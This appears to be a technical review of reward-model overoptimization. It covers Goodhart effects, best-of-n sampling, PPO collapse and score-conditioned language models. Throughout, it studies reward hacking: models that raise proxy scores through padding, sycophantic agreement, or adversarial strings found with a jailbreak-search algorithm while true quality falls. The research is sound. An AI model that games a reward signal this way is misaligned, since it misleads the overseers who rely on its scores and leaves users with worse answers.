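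Quality helps an answer pass less as the threshold rises. An answer of quality v passes a threshold t if its error exceeds t − v. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ and the threshold is 100. An answer of quality 0 needs an error above 100, and an answer of quality 1 needs an error above 99, which is only 3% more likely. At a threshold of 1,000 the advantage shrinks to 0.3%, so quality has almost the same distribution among the passing answers as among all answers. The assumption about quality's tail rules out the other explanation for an extreme score, that the answer is extraordinarily good.

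With normal error, the advantage grows instead. If the error has variance 1 and the threshold is 10, the answer of quality 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as the answer of quality 0. By Theorem 6, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit as t rises if the error is independent of quality, the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential (as a normal tail does), and quality has no upper limit.

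*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case between these two, assuming that quality is bounded and independent of the error. With normal error, quality at extreme scores approaches its maximum, and with heavy-tailed error it returns to the base average. With Laplace error, whose tail is exactly exponential, quality levels off in between. Suppose half the base answers are correct (V = 1), half are wrong (V = 0), and the error follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1. Above a score of 1, a correct answer is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as a wrong one to get any particular score, so 73% of the answers are correct however high the requested score is.

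When error is heavy-tailed, a modest request can improve quality even where an extreme one would not. In simulations of best-of-n sampling, Kwa and colleagues drew quality and error independently from various distributions and increased n to 65,536. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, quality rose at first, then usually began to decline at an n of about 100 to 1,000. With extremely heavy-tailed errors, quality never rose noticeably.

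### Catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues coined "catastrophic Goodhart" mainly for a result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some models have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero. One such model gives answers that score above some very large t with probability c/t. This adds about c to the average score, while the KL divergence required goes to zero as t grows. Apart from these rare answers, the model behaves almost exactly like the base model, so its average quality need not be any higher.

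Conditioning can't produce this combination. A threshold request with a KL divergence near zero keeps almost every answer, so it barely changes the average score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for best-of-n sampling. It proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the proxy score can grow no faster than a power of log n, which rules out the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. Conditioning can still produce the milder form in Theorem 5, where a user requests an extreme score and gets average quality.

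### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. One, based on the 1.4-billion-parameter language model Pythia, gave 30,000 sequences of random tokens scores that looked roughly normally distributed. The other, Starling 7B, gave scores that also looked roughly normal on 16,000 short texts by a Llama chat model. On random tokens, Starling's scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the tests did not establish whether they were heavy-tailed in the formal sense.

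They also searched for strings that Starling scored unusually high, using an algorithm designed to find inputs that break chatbots' safeguards. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary Llama texts, and Llama would produce it with probability of about e^(−1340). A model that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 points on average. Requesting the top 1 in 600,000 answers would lead to about the same divergence and, according to Kwa and colleagues, a far larger gain.

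These results suggest light-tailed errors, since a heavy-tailed error would normally make the score heavy-tailed too. However, they cover only two fairly small and now old reward models, and a few tens of thousands of samples provide no information about rarer answers. A heavy tail can also stay hidden even when n is large. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, one of the milder heavy-tailed errors still produced no decline at n = 512, although in theory one must eventually occur.

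The larger problem is that both conditioning theorems assume error and quality are independent. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption "seems to be violated in practice". Length bias clearly violates it, because padding raises the error and can also lower quality.

### Quality can fall

A small model of length bias shows what such a dependence can do. Let q be the substance of an answer and L its length, measured in standard deviations from the average, which is also the ideal length. Both are independent standard normals across the base distribution. The reward model adds them up, while true quality suffers when an answer is too long or too short:

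U = q + L,
V = q − L²/2.

An answer that is one standard deviation too long gains 1 point of proxy score and loses 0.5 points of quality. At three standard deviations, it gains 3 points and loses 4.5. The error is X = U − V = L + L²/2, so the reward model overrates the longest answers most.

Since q and L are interchangeable in the score, each averages u/2 among answers that score u, and each varies around that average with variance 1/2. The average of L² is therefore u²/4 + 1/2. Substituting this into V gives

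E[V | U = u] = u/2 − 1/4 − u²/8.

| Requested score | Share of base answers scoring at least this | Average substance | Average length | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base distribution) | 100% | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.23% | 2 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.001% | 3 | 3 | −1.75 |

Quality peaks at a requested score of 2 and then falls. Requesting a 4 gives the same quality as requesting a 0, and requesting a 6 gives much lower quality than making no request. Answers to a request for a 6 have excellent substance, but their padding lowers quality more than the substance raises it. Quality also falls as threshold requests become stricter, averaging 0.18 for the top tenth of answers, −0.17 for the top hundredth and −0.72 for the top thousandth.

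Quality rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, so this is overoptimization. Gao and colleagues fitted the same rise and fall to their experiments with best-of-n sampling and PPO. Here, conditioning on the score is enough to produce it, without any gradient, search or training error.

Applying the other two reweightings to the same base distribution gives a direct comparison:

| Method | Highest average quality | Setting at the peak | KL divergence at which quality is back to −0.50 |
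|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold conditioning | 0.20 | about the top sixth | 6.1 nats |
| Best-of-n sampling | 0.16 | n ≈ 10 | about 5.4 nats |
| KL-penalized reinforcement learning, at its optimum | 0.00 | β = 1 | 4.0 nats |

Conditioning does somewhat better than the other two methods, for the same reason that it produced slightly less flattery in the earlier comparison, but all three eventually do worse than the base distribution.

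The tail of the error can't explain the fall, because L + L²/2 is light-tailed by the definition above. We can check this by shuffling the errors among the answers, which keeps their distribution the same but makes them independent of quality. Average quality at extreme scores would then level off at 0.75, well above the base average, instead of falling without limit.

### What the length example assumes

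The most important assumption is that each added unit of length does more harm than the last, while the reward model's bonus per unit stays constant. If each unit instead reduced quality by a fixed amount k, so that V = q − kL, average quality would be (1 − k)u/2, which rises steadily with u if k is below 1 and falls steadily if k is above 1. A peak requires a feature that does little harm in moderation and a lot in excess, and a reward model that has not learned how fast the harm grows. Padding and flattery are plausible examples. A polite opening sentence barely affects the reader, but five paragraphs of politeness would make the answer hard to find.

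The example also assumes that the data contain extremely long answers. If a developer removed every answer more than two standard deviations above the average length, an answer could score 6 only through exceptional substance, and the average quality at a requested score of 6 would be about 2.9 instead of −1.75. But answers scoring 6 would be roughly a twelfth as common as before, so a real model would have much less to learn from.

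Finally, the numbers depend on the units and on the normal distributions, so they can't be used to predict the score at which a real model's quality would peak. That peak could be far beyond any score in the data, in which case no request within the observed range would reach it.

### Other kinds of dependence

The size of the error can also depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that is correct on average at every level of quality. Quality is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, because only those have any error. As the score increases, average quality approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues report, because the better answers in that range need less error to reach an extreme score. With either limit, average quality stops rising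 even though the error is light-tailed and unbiased.

Gui and colleagues prove a more general version. If the error is normal and its variance is largest at one particular level of quality, the average quality at extreme scores converges to that level. At a score of s, differences in variance affect the log-probability in proportion to s², while differences in quality affect it only in proportion to s, so variance has the larger effect when s is large enough. Requesting an extreme score therefore produces the worst answers if the reward model is least reliable on them. In simulations of best-of-n sampling with errors that shrank as quality rose, quality declined in four of six settings, and in the most severe one it ended below that of a random answer. The reward model still ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time in one of the settings where quality declined.

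Heavy tails and dependence can also combine. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They trace the difference to the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong law in which large errors occur mostly on poor answers. Quality averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and it falls towards 0 at high thresholds. In this example, quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the error's tail alone is not enough to predict how a high request will affect quality.

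### Do real reward models have these patterns?

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) looked for unequal errors in six current reward models. They used problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and 10,000 answers to each. If scores are normally distributed among both correct and wrong answers, and correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger variance, best-of-n accuracy rises and then falls as n grows. The mean and variance conditions both held in about 71% of cases.

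This probably overstates the danger. In the three datasets for which Yano and colleagues describe the scores in detail, the wrong answers' scores often had a long tail on the low side, which increases the variance without making any wrong answer more likely to score highest. For the four reward models with full results, accuracy averaged over all problems was still rising at n = 8,192, although it fell sharply on the subset of problems where they identified reward hacking.

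Gui and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They compared 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt, and measured how often the four highest-scoring answers were correct. A perfectly trained return-conditioned model would have the same accuracy if asked for the top eighth. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all in code generation, the top four answers were correct less often than a random answer. In those cases, the return-conditioned model would write worse programs when a user requested a high score. In the other 59, requesting the top eighth would not lower accuracy on average, though stricter requests might.

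Quality can therefore fall, but it doesn't have to. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) lists four ways quality can change as n increases in best-of-n sampling: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then recover, or fall throughout. Reinforcement learning also involves search, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) reports that quality rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments in small artificial environments.

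Best-of-n results can also miss a drop in quality that a return-conditioned model would show. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling can smooth away a turn in the relationship between score and quality but can never create one. Best-of-n averages over a range of high scores, whereas requesting an exact score gives the quality at that score alone. If quality drops only in the top 1% of answers, best-of-4 sampling will rarely select one of them, but a user who requests the highest available score may get one every time.

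## What have best-of-n sampling and PPO shown about overoptimization?

Whether quality falls at high proxy scores depends on how real reward models err. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from best-of-n sampling and PPO. Best-of-n sampling is the better comparison for return conditioning because PPO adds search.

### The scaling laws of Gao and colleagues

Asking people to rate answers at every stage of an optimization run is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and used its scores as the gold scores. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling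 and PPO, and tracked the gold score.

With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set that model's average gold score to zero. The fitted curves are

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where R is the average gold score. The constants α and β differ between proxies and between the two methods, and this β has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast optimization improves quality at first, and β how strongly it damages quality later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

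The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The length example in the previous section behaves almost the same way under best-of-n sampling, peaking at 1.4 nats and returning to its starting level at about 5.4. Under the ideal KL-penalized optimum, the change in quality in that example is exactly d(1 − d/2), the same form as the best-of-n curve. The measured PPO curve has a logarithm instead and returns to zero only at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. This suggests that PPO, which Gao and colleagues mostly ran without a penalty, passes through different policies than the ideal optimum does.

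Larger proxy reward models led to less overoptimization, with β falling smoothly as model size increased. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

Increasing the size of the language model barely changed overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than a smaller one and gained less from optimization, but the KL divergence at which its gold score peaked and the gap between its proxy and gold scores were almost the same. If this carries over to return conditioning, scaling up the conditioned model without improving the reward model would not remove the exploits.

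Gao and colleagues attribute the later fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. Their example is a proxy trained only on examples where longer answers were better, which keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Regression to the mean alone would slow the rise but not cause a fall.

New labels can delay overoptimization. If developers split a PPO run into k equal stages and retrain the reward model on new comparisons before each one, the reinforcement learning formula gives an extra gold score of βd ln k, assuming that α and β stay constant and the stages' distances sum to d. A loop such as *Quark*'s, which keeps the same reward model, doesn't get this benefit.

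The experiment's main weakness is that its gold judge is itself a reward model. The experiment therefore can't detect flaws that the judge shares with its proxies, or differences between the judge's scores and what people want.

### Why KL divergence is a poor yardstick

In these experiments, PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and it also began to overoptimize at a larger divergence. These results do not show that PPO is less prone to overoptimization.

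KL divergence counts every change in the outputs, including changes that affect neither score. If a model uses British spelling in 1% of its answers and training raises that to 100%, the KL divergence from the original model is 4.6 nats, the same as a request for the top 1% of answers would produce. PPO changes the model at every step, and much of the resulting change can be of the kind that affects neither score. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas that of best-of-n sampling grows only with ln n.

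Best-of-n sampling reweights the base model's answers by proxy score alone, leaving the relative probabilities of equally scored answers unchanged. This produces a given distribution of proxy scores with the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model. A perfectly trained return-conditioned model does the same. At equal KL divergence, both will therefore tend to optimize the proxy more strongly than PPO, which can increase both real improvement and reward model exploitation.

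When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, best-of-n sampling and PPO looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n sampling, but it then peaked at a higher gold score.

Proxy score is also the natural measure to use for return conditioning, because the user sets it directly. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues propose testing Decision Transformers by requesting each proxy score in turn and measuring the gold score that the model achieves.

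### Best-of-n sampling on problems with checkable answers

Later experiments judged answers against known solutions instead of using a gold reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, and selected among them with an open reward model from OpenAssistant. They used two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

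| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 | n = 512, score minus novelty | n = 512, lowest novelty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Best-of-n sampling with n = 512 gives a KL divergence of about 5.2 nats. A return-conditioned model would have the same divergence if a user requested the top 1 in 190 answers.

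The last two columns show results for a remedy that Yu and colleagues call caution, a form of pessimism about unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary GSM8K answers. Its error is larger on answers unlike those, so they subtract that error from the reward model's score as a penalty for novelty. On GSM8K, this removed most of the decline. On BigBench-Hard at n = 512, choosing the least novel answer and ignoring the reward model worked best.

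In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, neatly numbered solution to a laundry problem first among 1,000 answers, even though it took half of the wrong person's load and reached the wrong total. With the novelty penalty, it ranked 996th. The answer also ignored the required format, so some of the gain from pessimism may come from better formatting.

Yano and colleagues found no such decline in average accuracy with current reward models. The choice of reward model probably explains much of the difference. Yu and colleagues used the OpenAssistant model because it did better than two newer models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and all three showed the decline on GSM8K. If a return-conditioned model were trained on scores from any of these three, its training data would include answers like the laundry solution under the highest labels.

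### PPO runs that collapsed

PPO can fail much more completely. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on raw proxy scores. The proxy score kept rising while the answers got worse. After one pass through the data, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate against the starting model was only 0.1% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, which uses a judge model to compare answers. The starting model would score 50% against itself.

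Of seven existing remedies, four did no better than raw PPO. Fu and colleagues' remedy replaces the score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of an answer from the starting model, and averages this over several such answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this average estimates the probability that an annotator would prefer the new answer to one from the starting model, so it can't exceed 1. The remedy raised the win rate to 70.8%.

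The transformation doesn't change how the answers to a prompt are ranked, so it would affect neither best-of-n sampling nor a request for the top tenth. The collapse must therefore have depended a good deal on the size of the scores and how PPO reacts to them. Fu and colleagues trace it partly to the critic, the network that estimates what score to expect, which learns poorly when rewards are very large. Their remedy made less difference under GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt and, like return conditioning, has no critic.

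The collapse also depended on the base model. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human preferences, Fu and colleagues ran raw PPO on four models:

- **Gemma2-2B** started to decline after about 10,000 steps, with the win rate falling gradually while the proxy score rose.
- **Gemma2-9B** showed the same pattern between 1,500 and 2,500 steps. Its proxy score then collapsed as well, and its win rate fell to zero.
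- **Llama3.1-8B** also went from overoptimization to a collapse of both measures, between about 2,600 and 4,200 steps.
- **Qwen3-4B-Base** improved gradually and never collapsed.

Once the proxy score falls too, the problem is no longer overoptimization, because the model does poorly even by the flawed measure. There is little reason to expect return conditioning to reproduce that failure. It is also unclear how much of Qwen3-4B-Base's stability comes from the base model itself, since each base model had its own reward model, learning rate and training duration.

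In the Gemma2-2B experiment, raising the KL penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score and improved the win rate. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping. In their runs, the penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given KL divergence.

### How much each method lengthens answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how PPO affects answer length. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks. PPO lengthened the average answer by 130% on general questions that call for long answers (WebGPT), 27% on technical questions (Stack) and 59% in conversation (RLCD).

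"A Long Way to Go" measured how much of PPO's improvement in proxy score came from longer answers. It sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after PPO within each group. Gains within the groups accounted for 2% of the total improvement on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD, and the rest came from writing longer answers. PPO with a reward for length alone, up to a target, did about as well with simulated human judges as PPO with the learned reward model, though those judges may also have a length bias.

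Singhal and colleagues did not select answers with their reward models, but their figures can be used to estimate how much best-of-8 sampling would lengthen answers. They report the average length of the longest of eight answers, which is the upper limit on average length for any best-of-8 method. They also report the correlation between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt: 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. If length and score are jointly normal, best-of-8 sampling closes that fraction of the gap between the average length of all answers and the upper limit.

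| Task | Before optimization | Best-of-8 (estimate) | Longest of 8 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 130 | 141 | 230 |
| Stack | 203 | 228 | 249 | 257 |
| RLCD | 59 | 98 | 117 | 94 |

On WebGPT, PPO lengthened answers far more than choosing among eight answers could. On RLCD, the estimated length for best-of-8 sampling is slightly above PPO's. Selection can therefore produce a large part of PPO's length increase with a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats from the base distribution. Larger values of n would lengthen answers further, but only up to the longest answers in the base distribution.

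Newer reward models may be less vulnerable. In four tests by Fein and colleagues, the rank correlation between length and score ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. These correlations aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, and some correlation is legitimate because a longer answer can be more informative. But if correlations of this size hold among answers to the same prompt, best-of-n sampling would add roughly half as much length as estimated above.

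PPO can still produce very long answers. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, PPO with the raw reward more than doubled the average length, while PPO with their bounded score increased it by about a third. Training with a reward model designed to ignore length produced the longest answers, which were four times as long as at the start.

Penalizing length directly can also backfire. In GRPO runs reported in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. Raw win rates can hide such trade-offs. In PPO experiments reported in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the method with the highest length-adjusted win rate did not have the highest raw win rate.

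### When optimization increases sycophancy

Length usually goes up under both methods, but sycophancy can go either way. Shapira and colleagues derive the conditions. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, let u be the answer's score quantile, and let β again be the weight of the KL penalty. The change in the rate of agreement is

best-of-n sampling: n · Cov(g, u^(n−1))
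KL-penalized optimum: Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

Both have the same form as the earlier identity for conditioning, Cov(g, 1[r ≥ t])/q. When g is 0 or 1, the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the base rate of agreement. If a model almost always corrects the user, these methods therefore have little agreement to amplify.

With a strong penalty, whether optimization raises or lowers agreement depends only on whether agreeing or correcting answers score higher on average. With a weaker penalty, a few extreme scores can reverse the effect. Suppose half the base answers agree with the user and score 1. The other half correct the user and score 0, except for one correction in a hundred that is good enough to score 5. The optimum raises agreement from 50% to 60% with β = 2, but lowers it to 3% with β = 0.5. The reversal is sharper with conditioning, where requesting a score of at least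 1 raises agreement to 99% and requesting at least 5 eliminates it.

Shapira and colleagues also work out when preference data lead a reward model to score agreeing answers higher, on average, than correcting ones. For every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they take the log-odds that an annotator prefers the agreeing answer, then average these values. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators correctly, an ideally trained reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when this mean is positive. If the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately correct, the mean has to exceed a margin that depends on the error.

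Annotators can prefer agreement in most comparisons without the reward model favouring it on average. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. They then choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are about −0.1, so the reward model favours correction on average. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt.

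### What happened to sycophancy under each method

In the best-of-n tests by Shapira and colleagues, described earlier, sycophancy rose only on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, as predicted. The share of such prompts was similar for three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Across all prompts combined, a model was more sycophantic after fine-tuning with PPO than before.

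Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting answers in these tests, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect an encouraging or assertive style. They also used an existing PPO checkpoint, so best-of-n sampling and PPO may not have optimized the same reward model.

The earlier paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) came closer to comparing best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning under one reward model, the one Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It measured whether an assistant changes its answer to match a user's suggestion (answer sycophancy), repeats a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet (mimicry), and praises a text more when the user likes it (feedback sycophancy). Best-of-n sampling up to n = 32 reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry, but mimicry and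 feedback sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

Mimicry thus fell under best-of-n sampling and rose under reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The optimization method may not explain the difference, because the best-of-n answers came from a version of Claude 1.3, while the reinforcement learning run started from a different model and used its own mix of prompts. By the covariance formula, a different base distribution could be enough to change the sign of the effect.

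Best-of-n sampling can also reduce sycophancy but leave much of it in place. Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers for each prompt from a model instructed to be sycophantic, then used the Claude 2 reward model to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers still endorsed the error. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%, presumably not to zero because some prompts had no correction among their 4,096 answers.

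Much of the sycophancy in language models may have little to do with reward models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on preferences. The preference stage raised it in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, the preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO) or a close variant, which trains on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, so the results are weak evidence about PPO.

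These results bear on return conditioning because it is a form of supervised learning. In the SmolLM3 family, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of agreement with users' opinions from 71% to 92%, and the preference stage did not change it. If developers build a scored dataset from such a model's answers, agreement will be common in the base distribution before anyone requests a high score.

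## Do language models conditioned on scores show the reward model's biases?

Several groups have trained language models on scored text and then requested high scores, mostly to see whether the method could replace reinforcement learning. Their results show signs of inherited biases. Answers often became longer, and in two experiments the proxy score rose while an independent judge's ratings improved little or not at all. These changes are hard to attribute to the requested score because, in most of the experiments, the researchers requested only one score, retrained the model on new samples, or graded its outputs with the scorer that supplied the labels.

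### Higher proxy scores without better answers

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two conditioned methods alongside PPO and best-of-n sampling in *AlpacaFarm*. They started from LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 example answers. Simulated annotators, built from 13 variants of OpenAI models and prompts, then compared pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions. The researchers flipped a quarter of these choices at random to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators. In the final test, the same annotators, without the flips, compared each method's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

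| Method | Training or selection | Simulated win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.7% |
| Binary reward conditioning | Learns from preferred and rejected answers, each with its own token | 32.4% |
| Quark, best bin only | Repeatedly samples, scores and trains on the top-scoring bin | 35.6% |
| Expert iteration | Fine-tunes once on best-of-n answers | 41.9% |
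| Best-of-1024 | Selects by proxy score | 45.0% |
| PPO | Updates the model towards higher proxy scores | 46.8% |

The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so Quark did no better than the starting model, and binary reward conditioning probably did slightly worse.

Neither is a clean test of return conditioning. Binary reward conditioning uses the annotators' choices as labels instead of a reward model's scores, so the labels carry the annotators' biases but none of the errors a reward model adds. Asking for a "preferred" answer also shifts the output only slightly. If the annotators' choices always followed one consistent ranking, the request would make an answer at score quantile u about 2u times as likely, the same as best-of-2 sampling, with a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. If a quarter of the choices were flipped, the factor would be 0.5 + u and the divergence 0.04 nats, compared with 2.30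 for a top-tenth request. Such a small shift could hardly produce a large improvement or visible overoptimization.

Quark uses a reward model, but Dubois and colleagues trained only on the top-scoring bin because in their early tests this worked better than training on all bins, so their model never saw low-scoring answers with low labels. They also drew new samples after every round and discarded the old ones, which reintroduces search. The proxy scores of the model's samples rose during training, but its final win rate was no higher than at the start. We can't tell from the final win rate alone whether quality rose and then fell or never rose.

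For PPO, best-of-n sampling and expert iteration, Dubois and colleagues did measure how the win rate changed as the proxy score increased. It rose and then fell, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, with both human and simulated annotators. Best-of-n sampling worked best at n ≈ 16, and PPO peaked after 40 to 80 steps. Most of the decline under best-of-n sampling came from the flipped choices. When Dubois and colleagues flipped 17.5% of the choices or none, the win rate kept rising with n. The noisy comparisons thus made the reward model's highest scores unreliable, and those scores would have been equally unreliable as labels for a return-conditioned model.

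In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) used a version of Quark that keeps all the labels to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. In each of ten rounds, they sampled 96 summaries for each of 2,048 posts, scored them with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and divided each post's summaries into fifths by score. They gave each fifth its own token and trained the model on two summaries from each. From the second round on, they generated the new summaries by prompting the model with the top fifth's token. Ranking the summaries separately for each post was crucial, which makes sense because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. A second version replaced the tokens with words, from "Excellent" down to "Horrible".

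| Model | Average proxy score | Increase in length | GPT-4 win rate against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.89 | – | – |
| PPO | 3.38 | 116% | – |
| Quark with tokens | 3.52 | 58% | 36% |
| Quark with words | 3.58 | 48% | 50% |

With tokens, Quark had a higher proxy score than PPO but lost nearly two thirds of the comparisons. GPT-4's own length bias may explain some of these losses, since PPO wrote the longest summaries. It can't explain all of them, because the version with words wrote slightly shorter summaries than the version with tokens and still tied with PPO.

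The comparison with the starting model is more important, but the evidence for it is indirect. Abadal Lloret and colleagues also trained a model on free-form written feedback, which won 51% of its comparisons with the starting model and 33% of those with PPO. The starting model would therefore probably win about a third of the time against PPO, and Quark's 36% is barely higher. If this estimate is right, raising the proxy score from 2.89 to 3.52 brought almost no improvement as judged by GPT-4, much as in AlpacaFarm.

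The repeated rounds make it difficult to blame conditioning alone. With perfect training, requesting the top fifth makes a summary at most five times as likely. Ten rounds could in principle make it almost ten million times as likely. A single request to a model trained on fixed data from the starting model could not produce an increase that large.

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, found a real improvement using fixed data. They fine-tuned small language models on customer conversations, generated replies and labelled each one by whether it was close enough in meaning to the human agent's reply. They then trained a Decision Transformer on all the labelled replies and requested replies with the top label. In one of their three datasets, the share of replies that passed the similarity test rose from 27.6% to 32.1%. Even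 a perfectly trained model would often fail this test, because it isn't given the human agent's reply.

People rated 100 of the replies on a scale from 1 to 3. Average similarity to the human reply rose from 1.98 to 2.36, and average relevance to the conversation rose from 2.62 to 2.85. Fine-tuning only on high-scoring replies, with no labels, achieved about three quarters of each gain, so most of the benefit came from selecting those replies. The scorer was hard to exploit because padding or flattery would rarely bring a reply closer to the agent's own words. Sodhi and colleagues therefore show that requesting a high score can improve replies when the score is hard to game, but their result is weak evidence about reward models trained on preferences.

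### When the training scorer also grades the outputs

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* used the same automatic scorer to label the training text and to grade the results in each of its three experiments. The scorers were Detoxify, which classifies toxic comments; Scrubadub, which detects personal information; and pycodestyle, which finds violations of Python's style guide. The models had 124 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. Requesting "good" text reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining to 0.0011.

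This drop shows that the model learned which text Detoxify labels as good, but people might rate that text differently. If Detoxify wrongly flagged polite sentences that mention a religion, the model would learn to avoid the subject after a "good" token, and Detoxify would score the change as an improvement. The Python experiment is less exposed to this problem because pycodestyle checks explicit rules, although code that follows them can still be useless.

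The score for personal information may favor long sentences, because it counts detected items per character. Depending on the threshold, a phone number could be labeled "good" in a long sentence but not in a short one. Comparing the lengths of sentences the model generates after each of the two tokens would show whether it learned this bias.

The researchers also tested the models without using the scorers. When asked for good text, the models in the toxicity and personal information experiments were slightly better than ordinary models at predicting the last word of a passage, but their writing was less varied. The models trained on Python solved fewer programming problems than ordinary ones. These tests can detect a general loss of ability, but they don't show whether text with a good score deserves that score.

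Abadal Lloret and colleagues had the same problem when they trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text. They used Google's Perspective API both to label the training text and to measure the toxicity of the model's output. Quark had originally reported a toxicity of 0.196 for its model. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested the same model with a later version of the API, they got 0.148, about a quarter less.

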